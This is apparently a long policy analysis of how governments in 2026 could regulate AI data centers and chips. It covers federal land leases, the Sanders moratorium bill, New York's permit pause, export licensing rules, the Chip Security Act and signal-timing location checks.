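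The government's leverage as a landlord depends on how much companies want its land. Stargate's Abilene site is on private land, in a county that offered tax breaks, and a company that dislikes federal terms can look for a similar site. Nobody knows how many would have done so, because the Energy Department never put Biden's terms to bidders. The requirement to match electricity use with new clean power every hour would probably have deterred companies more than the terms on AI models, since builders on private land can burn natural gas, as some Stargate sites will. A lease that required only testing and security might have lost few bidders, although some developers would still have hesitated to show the government an unreleased model.

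Local opposition is making federal land more attractive. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming that opposition as one of the administration's aims, and builders should place more value on sites that New York's pause on permits or a hostile town council cannot block. The new permitting act reduces federal land's advantage, since it shortens the wait for private projects that need federal approval. Federal officials also cannot promise a builder everything it needs, and at Paducah, Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract.

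The stronger objection is that leases cover few sites. A developer could accept testing at Paducah and train its most sensitive models on private land. The government could close that gap by demanding access to all of a tenant's models, wherever it trains them. But that would be a duty on the developer written into a property contract, and it would give the developer a much stronger reason to rent elsewhere.

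More modest terms may still be possible at Savannah River, where officials selected Amentum in July only for lease negotiations. If each phase of the lease must be signed separately, the government could also ask for model testing later, when Amentum wants more land and may already have an AI developer as a tenant.

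## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act and New York's pause on permits

A landlord can set terms only for companies that want its land. Congress could also reach companies that build on private land, by forbidding construction until it has passed safety rules. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 would ban building or upgrading AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed further laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release.

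New York's governor paused some data center permits in July, and in November voters in dozens of communities backed restrictions or bans. Several of these measures also use megawatts as the trigger, but their supporters mainly want to keep electricity bills down, protect water supplies and limit noise for neighbors.

### A halt on buildings to get a rule on models

The U.S. Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction on the day the bill became law. Work may not "commence or proceed", so builders would also have to stop work on half-finished sites. Sanders introduced the bill two days before Crusoe announced Microsoft as the customer for the ninth and tenth buildings at Abilene. If Congress had passed it at once, Crusoe would not have been allowed to finish those buildings, even though it had a tenant for them.

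To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the wealth from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

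One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so a builder could not ask a court to declare that Congress had met the conditions. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The bill uses data center construction as leverage and places no safety duty on a model or its developer. Much of the computing capacity that Anthropic has ordered for 2028 and later probably depends on unfinished buildings, so a halt would give Anthropic and its suppliers a strong reason to want a deal in Congress. But they would have no way to earn an exemption. Even if a developer passed every safety test, its landlord would still have to wait for Congress. Biden's lease terms, by contrast, let a company get land by agreeing to help the government's testers, among other things.

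The bill's findings are mostly warnings about AI itself. The sponsors quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. They also quote the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The bill would instead pause construction, which is easier to verify because an inspector can see building work from the road. Enforcing a pause on training requires knowing what thousands of chips are doing, and cloud companies can only partly tell.

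### Two ways to qualify

A site can count as an AI data center because of its use or its equipment. The use test covers sites used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The equipment test covers sites above 20 megawatts that also have either liquid cooling for the electronics or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers.

An official can apply the equipment test to a set of drawings, but the use test works badly before a site opens because nobody is using the site yet. A builder might exploit this by putting only one air-cooled server in each rack. Eight H100 chips, the usual number in one server, take about 11 kilowatts with their share of networking and cooling, so the site would stay under the equipment test's limit, though it would waste floor space and need longer cables. The site would fall under the use test once a developer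 began large training runs there, but by then the building would be finished, and the moratorium would block only later upgrades.

The equipment test also covers facilities unrelated to dangerous models. Supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics often have liquid cooling, the largest draw more than 20 megawatts, and the bill has no exemption for research. A Bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in liquid would also qualify, so the bill might have stopped Lancium's original 200-megawatt plan for Abilene. An older style of data center, with air cooling and 10-kilowatt racks, could draw 60 megawatts without meeting the equipment test.

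Existing data centers could keep operating. Under the bill, OpenAI could train any model in the eight working buildings at Abilene and release it without federal approval. It is less clear whether OpenAI could install newer chips there, because the bill forbids "upgrading" without defining it. If upgrading includes replacing chips, the moratorium would gradually affect existing sites as their machines aged. If it doesn't, owners could multiply their computing power without putting up new buildings.

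### What 20 megawatts can train

Megawatts are an attractive trigger because a utility needs the figure years before the chips arrive. How much a site can train depends on the chips, and a rough estimate takes three assumptions:

- Each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.
- Its top speed is 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and it averages 40% of that.
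- The whole site works on one training run.

On these assumptions, 20 megawatts supports about 14,300 chips, which together perform 5.7 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. The higher figure is the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two buildings at Abilene comes to about 254,000 H100-equivalents on 206 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts for each H100's worth of speed. With that equipment, a 20-megawatt site would need 12 days for 10^25 FLOP and just under four months for 10^26. The same sum for the other power limits in this section gives:

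| Power limit | Days to 10^25 FLOP: H100s | Newer chips | Days to 10^26 FLOP: H100s | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (the federal bill and New York's bill) | 20 | 12 | 203 | 117 |
| 25 MW (four Ohio communities) | 16 | 9 | 162 | 94 |
| 50 MW (New York's order) | 8 | 5 | 81 | 47 |

Given enough time, a site just under any of these limits could therefore train a model that Biden's order would have covered. When chips next double in speed per watt, training times will halve again, so a fixed megawatt limit will leave more and more computing unregulated. The equipment test would also cover many sites that will never train a model.

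A company could also try to avoid a power limit by splitting a project across sites. The federal bill adds together "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" with the same owner or operator. Running one training job across two 15-megawatt sites would avoid the trigger if "connected" means only a shared road or power line, but not if it includes a fast network link.

### New York's pause

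Concern about the electricity grid led New York to its pause. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers there, roughly ten campuses the size of Abilene, and more than 8 of those gigawatts joined the queue in 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client guide, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). On June 4 the legislature passed a bill that would freeze state permits for a year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill and instead signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, which made New York the first state with a pause in force. Her staff told reporters that an order was the quickest route while talks with legislators continued, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

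The order applies to data centers that use or can use at least 50 megawatts. The state's environmental department must set aside their applications for discretionary permits, the kind officials can refuse, unless an application was already complete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), another law firm's guide, stresses that the order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary permit from the department may go ahead.

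The pause ends when the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. Quartz (2026) reported that the pause would last no more than a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline in the order for the study.

King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, quotes the governor on higher utility bills, damage to the water supply and noise. Her public case for the pause had little to do with what AI models can do. The exemptions fit her aims only loosely. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt, though a university's machines draw as much power as anyone else's. An AI company might argue that a site where it only trains experimental models counts as research. If the state agreed, the pause would exempt the work that most worries Sanders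 while still blocking data centers used to stream films.

Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they fit an exemption or can redesign their project to stay below 50 megawatts. Such a redesign may be a good result for the grid, since a 49-megawatt data center strains it less than a 200-megawatt one, but it would do little for AI safety. The order adds up power use only on the same or neighboring sites, so a developer could build two 49-megawatt data centers in different counties and link them for a training run.

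### The bill on its way to Hochul

The legislature's bill would be stricter in some ways. The New York State Assembly's text of the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 20 megawatts of peak demand and bars the environmental department from issuing any approval for a new large data center for one year. It exempts projects already under construction when the freeze takes effect, renewals and changes to existing permits, and research facilities controlled by a public institution. The definition covers data processing, web hosting and support for streaming, with no separate test for AI.

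Before the state could approve a large data center, the company would have to hold and pay for a public hearing in the host community and explain the center's expected energy and water use. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge them the full cost of their service. The environmental department would have to publish a report on data centers within eighteen months of the bill becoming law. The freeze lasts only a year, so the state could resume issuing permits before it had finished studying what conditions they should include.

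New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) presents the bill as a package of environmental review, utility rates and labor protections. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reports that the state's Business Council called the requirements unworkable, while the head of a pipe fitters' union association opposed only the freeze. The association's members had trained for years to build data centers and wanted the jobs.

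Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* reported in June that Hochul would have until December to approve the bill. It had still not reached her desk on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). If Hochul signs it, the freeze will extend to projects between 20 and 50 megawatts that the order does not cover. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April.

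### The November ballots

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the measures in Ohio. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and five other communities banned all data centers. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

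Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility costs and pollution.

Measuring data centers by megawatts suits most of these worries well. A 50-megawatt data center needs the same power lines whether it trains a model or stores photographs, so a change of tenant does not affect them. The town also knows how many megawatts the data center will use when it votes. It cannot judge a future tenant's models, but it does not need to if its concern is the water supply.

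### Keeping the work from moving

A data center turned away by one town may just move to a neighboring one. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the institute argues that only the federal government can solve this problem, partly because a data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole territory.

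A national halt would have the same problem at the border, which the Sanders bill addresses with an export ban. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI training or deployment, in any country without laws comparable to those Congress would have to pass under the bill. Those laws cover union jobs and utility bills as well as the approval of AI products, so probably no country would qualify at first, and Britain and Japan would lose access to American AI hardware along with China.

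The ban would not stop a country from using hardware it already has or can make itself. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, opposed the moratorium, saying "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China," according to the Washington Examiner. The bill's own findings give this objection some support, because they quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as favoring a slowdown if other countries slow down too. The bill would stop American construction first and pressure other countries afterward. That could work if they depend on American chips for long enough, but it is not the pause that Hassabis and Amodei said they would support.

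### Would a halt replace oversight?

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a pause on building does not hold AI companies accountable. While construction is paused, companies can still release models that no outsider has tested. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly objects that arbitrary limits on one kind of building leave the underlying policy problems unsolved.

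Sanders can reasonably reply that the halt is a way to get oversight, since the bill makes federal approval of AI products a condition for building again. Critics can answer that a Congress willing to pass the moratorium could pass the approval law directly. They are probably right about the votes, but they underrate the effect on lobbying. A company that dislikes regulation gains from delay today, but during a halt it would lose money every month that approval was delayed.

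But it might just as well spend that money lobbying for repeal. A company willing to accept safety approval would still have to wait for agreement on union labor, job losses and electricity prices, so repeal could easily look quicker. Congress has just sped up federal permits for data centers and is unlikely to pass the moratorium.

The halt would also affect companies unequally. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to prevent. For example, Google could keep training in its own data centers, while a new competitor could not build any and would have to look for machines to rent at rising prices. Developers short of computing power could also move chips from serving users to training, so the halt might slow the use of AI well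 before it slowed the largest training runs.

South Dakota's law offers a simpler option for lawmakers worried mainly about utility bills and water. According to the Washington Examiner, the state rejected a moratorium and instead required large data centers to pay their own costs, while local governments kept the power to block them. A builder can meet such conditions and continue construction.

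The reporting requirement in the Sanders bill draws little argument, but it may be the bill's most useful part for people worried about models. The Energy Department would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including existing ones, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. The reports would cover finances, water, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not the number of chips, their speed or the company using them. If Congress added those items, the government would get the information that Biden's cluster reports would have provided, plus the user's name, without stopping any construction.

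## Export licenses for data centers abroad

The Sanders bill would use chip exports to press other countries into passing AI laws. The United States already licenses those exports, mainly to keep China from using American chips for military AI. The licenses also give it some control over data centers abroad, where American building permits don't apply. A company in Abu Dhabi can build a data center without American permission, but it can't easily train a leading model without Nvidia's chips.

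BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote the 2024 reporting proposal, also issues export licenses for data centers abroad. It first measured individual chips, then began vetting whole facilities, and in January 2025 added the weights of finished models to its control list.

### Limits on a single chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

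The first limit, in October 2022, was a performance score of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but calculated just as fast. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the link-speed condition. BIS also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operate.

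Anyone with a data sheet can check a chip's score, but the score is the same whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory uses the chip. BIS therefore still had to ask, for every large order, who would run the chips and for whom.

### One approval for a whole facility

In September 2024 BIS created a program that asked those questions once per data center. An operator that passed became a "validated end user", and American suppliers could then ship to it without a separate license for each order, as BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) explains. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were not eligible. The rule in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lays out the process:

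1. **Application.** The operator listed its current and potential customers and any dealings with companies on American blacklists. It described its guards, network, staff access and cybersecurity, and how much compute each intended use required.
2. **Host government.** The operator's national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances that the technology would stay secure.
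3. **Review.** The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments examined the application together, including the operator's record on export controls and its consent to inspections.
4. **Approval.** BIS sent a letter listing the permitted equipment and the conditions. A condition might bar certain people from the site, or cap the computing power that the operator could supply to countries of concern. BIS then published the operator's name and locations in its regulations.
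5. **Supervision.** Twice a year the operator reported its stock of chips, its customers and how it was using its compute. American officials could inspect the site and its records.

The operator could move chips between its own approved sites, but it needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else.

BIS would have learned far more this way than from Biden's cluster reports. But an operator that applied before construction could only forecast its customers and workloads, and the twice-yearly reports would be slow to correct that forecast. At a campus the size of Abilene, a customer could train a very large model within days and leave months before the next report was due. Inspectors might later find the run in the records, but the customer would already have the model's weights.

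The program also did little to address what a model could do. BIS wanted to keep chips away from hostile users. A trusted customer that trained a dangerous model and guarded it well would have met the published criteria.

### Country tiers and quotas

In its last week, the Biden administration extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the entire world. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) then exempted some buyers, depending mostly on where they were headquartered.

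| Group | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany | No national quota. Buyers abroad had to certify how they would use the chips |
| Most other countries, including the Gulf states, India and Poland | Quotas, with larger amounts for approved data center operators |
| China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes | Almost none |

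In the middle group, a single buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Larger orders counted toward a national quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Beyond that quota, each company approved under a revised version of the 2024 program could receive around 320,000 H100s in any one country by the end of 2027.

American and allied cloud companies could apply for a single approval covering their data centers worldwide. They could then place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group, and up to 25% in all countries outside the allied group combined. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The computing power allowed under these percentages would have grown with the industry, whereas the national quotas were fixed amounts that would soon have looked small as chips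 got faster. Two buildings at Abilene hold about as much computing power as five of those quotas.

Approved operators had to follow security guidelines for their buildings, networks, staff and suppliers. In principle, the quotas gave each government a reason to help its operators comply, because a country whose operators met American standards could import several times more chips.

### A threshold that moves with open models

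The same rule controlled the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. A developer needed a license to send the weights abroad if it had trained the model with 10^26 operations or more, but transfers to companies based in allied countries were mostly exempt. If such a company stored the weights outside those countries, the facility holding them had to meet three of the security guidelines.

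BIS did not control open-weight models, since anyone can download them. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without BIS having to revise it. But BIS would not have controlled how fast it rose, and a Chinese company could have loosened the American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

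The rule also covered training abroad. BIS treated a foreign data center full of controlled chips much like a foreign factory full of American machine tools, so American export law applied to the weights it produced, including any later fine-tuned version. BIS also warned cloud companies about customers from outside the allied group who wanted to train a model above the threshold. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, and it risked a charge of aiding a violation if the customer exported them without a license.

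This measure came closer than any other so far to covering every stage. BIS could limit the chips before a data center opened, inspect the facility while it operated, and block the export of model weights after training. But the control on weights only restricted who could receive a model. A developer could still sell access to it from an American data center without testing it.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

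Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, and with the rest from January 15, 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and days before the first deadline the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, though the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

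The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found on May 12, 2026 that the press release in which BIS announced the cancellation of a regulation was itself a rule, and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding changed little in practice, but it left exporters less sure which rules applied.

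The Diffusion Rule had moved an older license requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to a different part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS said on Sunday, May 31, that it had not. The guidance added that "bona fide operators of data centers" could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". As Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, BIS did not define "bona fide". It had evidently decided that it could not easily shut down working data centers over a rule that their owners had reasonably misunderstood.

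In 2026 the administration also drafted and then abandoned a replacement with tiers based on the amount of compute. Shipments that could train larger models would have faced more scrutiny, though a buyer could have tried to avoid it by splitting a large order into several small ones.

### H200 chips for China

Meanwhile BIS made some exports to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, starting January 15, 2026, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the conditions. Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, falls within the limits, while the newer chips at Abilene exceed them.

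An exporter must certify that its exports will not delay American customers' orders. Its shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers, describe its physical security and keep banned users from accessing the chips remotely. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must name the intended remote users in countries of concern.

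The laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not how the chip will be used. None of these conditions limits how many chips may go into one building. A buyer that received licenses for 100,000 H200s could put them all on one network and perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore. Renting them was easier for such a company.

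### Renting what a company cannot buy

In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that a foreign customer who uses a program on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, has received nothing that the rules control. Similarly, a Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought, because renting them did not move them.

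Supporters of controls reply that the developer wants the computation and can take the finished weights home. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer accusing China of dodging controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". There is also a decent case against controls. A cloud company can see roughly how heavily a customer is using the chips and can cut the customer off, which nobody can do after selling the chips outright. Foreign customers who lose access may also turn to Chinese suppliers, and American companies would then lose both the revenue and the ability to monitor use. These arguments are stronger when customers use the chips to serve users than when they train models, because cutting off a customer after training does not recover the weights.

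The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the question by extending export controls to remote use, but it was still pending at the end of July. That month lawmakers moved to add three other export measures to the annual defense bill, apparently the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers these three measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defense bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by mid-October. The Remote Access Security Act had apparently not become law when BIS acted on its own in November.

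### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its rule on November 19, and it took effect the same day. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Instead of declaring that renting is an export, the rule puts the condition on the chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. (The text refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, because of an executive order on terminology.)

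"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is only about 750 H100s, whereas Biden's 2023 order required reports on clusters of around 100,000. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. BIS could defend the low figure because it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and serving users takes far fewer chips than training.

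Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would apparently stay below the limit. It would struggle to use all 7,000 chips for one training run, but it could use them to serve many users.

An operator also needs a license if its data center's use changes later. If an operator in Thailand begins by serving Thai banks and then rents a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer, it needs a license at that point, even though no chip has moved. American export law treats a change of use or user within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. Operators already supplying such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements contestable, understandably, since BIS had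 twice told the industry that renting was not an export.

The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. This exemption will be difficult to enforce, because a social media company may well train language models on the same machines.

BIS also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

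| Destination or item | Does the exporter need a license? |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes. BIS considers H200-class chips case by case |
| Subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere | Yes |
| Countries that BIS already controlled before 2025, such as the UAE | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American companies whose suppliers report the shipments |
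| Other countries | Only if the exporter knows that a data center will supply significant computing power to companies from embargoed countries |
| Model weights | No longer on the control list, although Commerce used export powers against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |

BIS added the five named countries because it thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on to someone else. Location checks on the chips might reduce this problem.

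The rule still doesn't cover foreign customers of data centers in the United States, but the Remote Access Security Act would. A narrower bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with Representative John Moolenaar would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

### A license for a campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a larger campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

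Each of those chips is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If G42 installed all of them on one network at the campus, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. An official who approved the sale could know that figure and the campus's owner, address, planned operators and guards, but not which models OpenAI would train there in 2029 or whether OpenAI would still be there.

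If OpenAI left, as it left the Abilene expansion, G42 could rent the chips to another developer, and the November rule would apply based on where that developer has its headquarters. G42 would need a new license to rent a few hundred of the chips to a Chinese developer, but the rule would require nothing if G42 rented all 35,000 to an Emirati developer whose model turned out to be very good at cyberattacks. The conditions on G42's own license might cover the second case, but only if the officials who wrote them had anticipated it.

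Export licenses give the government leverage that a building permit does not, because the chips will arrive over several years. A gigawatt campus needs many times more chips than the 2025 approval covered. If G42 breaks its promises about one shipment, BIS can refuse the next without shutting down the part of the campus already running. This leverage weakens once the campus is full, then partly returns when the owner wants faster chips.

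BIS could attach conditions about models to these later approvals. It could require G42 to give notice before any customer begins a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and to rent only to developers that let American or Emirati testers examine the resulting model. G42 would have to pass the second duty on to its customers by contract, as the holder of a federal lease would. A developer that disliked these terms could train in Texas instead, where it would not need an export license.

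## The Chip Security Act: duties that travel with the chip

An export license covers one sale. The chips may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches them on, and BIS often cannot tell where they ended up. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether anyone has diverted an exported AI chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo.

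The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Neither Mast's statement nor the bill addresses what a model can do.

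### What would count as a check

Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, offered a revised text in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. It covers the data center chips and servers on BIS's advanced computing list, and leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, describes four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

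- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the user has approval to keep the chips;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company that controls, operates and repairs them, or by another organization that Commerce trusts;
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

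Commerce would choose among them, and could ask for different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. Microsoft might only have to attest to the chips in its data center in Malaysia, while an unknown startup nearby might have to accept inspectors.

The committee's March text has a similar list. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips around before the auditors came. The complaint is fair, because an owner who knows the date of an inspection could borrow chips for the day unless the auditors check serial numbers.

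If the president signs the June text at the end of 2026, its deadlines work out as follows:

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule, and newly exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
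| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman points out that the first version of the bill, from May 2025, gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism. That version also said Commerce "shall" require stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, while the later texts say "may".

The June text doesn't settle who has these duties. It requires Commerce to ask the public which "categories of persons" the rule should cover. It exempts companies that only manufacture chips to someone else's design, such as the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. That probably leaves Nvidia, the server makers, the resellers and the data center operators as the companies the rule could cover. If a duty travels with the chip, some company must be responsible for it at each stage, and with every resale one company may assume that another is doing the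 checking.

The Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, any feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware for location checks. Commerce could waive requirements that hurt American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

### Into the defense bill

By December 4, 2026, the Act was on its way into the defense bill but was not yet law. The day before, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it and two other chip measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and expected the final text within days. Scott had not previously signaled support, according to the Politico report that Political Wire relays in *Tim Scott Endorses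 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law in some form. Negotiators may have changed the June text, and even a one-word change could matter a lot.

### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification works by measuring delay. A server at a known place sends a chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

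greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Suppose BIS has approved a chip for a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in the same city sends the chip a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. The signal has to travel both ways in that time, so the chip can be at most 500 kilometers from the server. A cautious regulator would put the limit at 750 kilometers to allow for radio links, which are faster than fiber. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China.

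If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers of the server, a circle that includes Shenzhen. But it could just as well be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. A fast answer can therefore rule out a prohibited location, while a slow one only gives investigators a reason to look. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles.

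Verifying a chip's location by timing signals is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The timing has to be very precise, because 20 miles of fiber adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip. Accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to tell an approved data center from a warehouse across town.

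A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot remove delay to make it look closer. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a device in Kuala Lumpur, so the check is only as good as the protection of that key.

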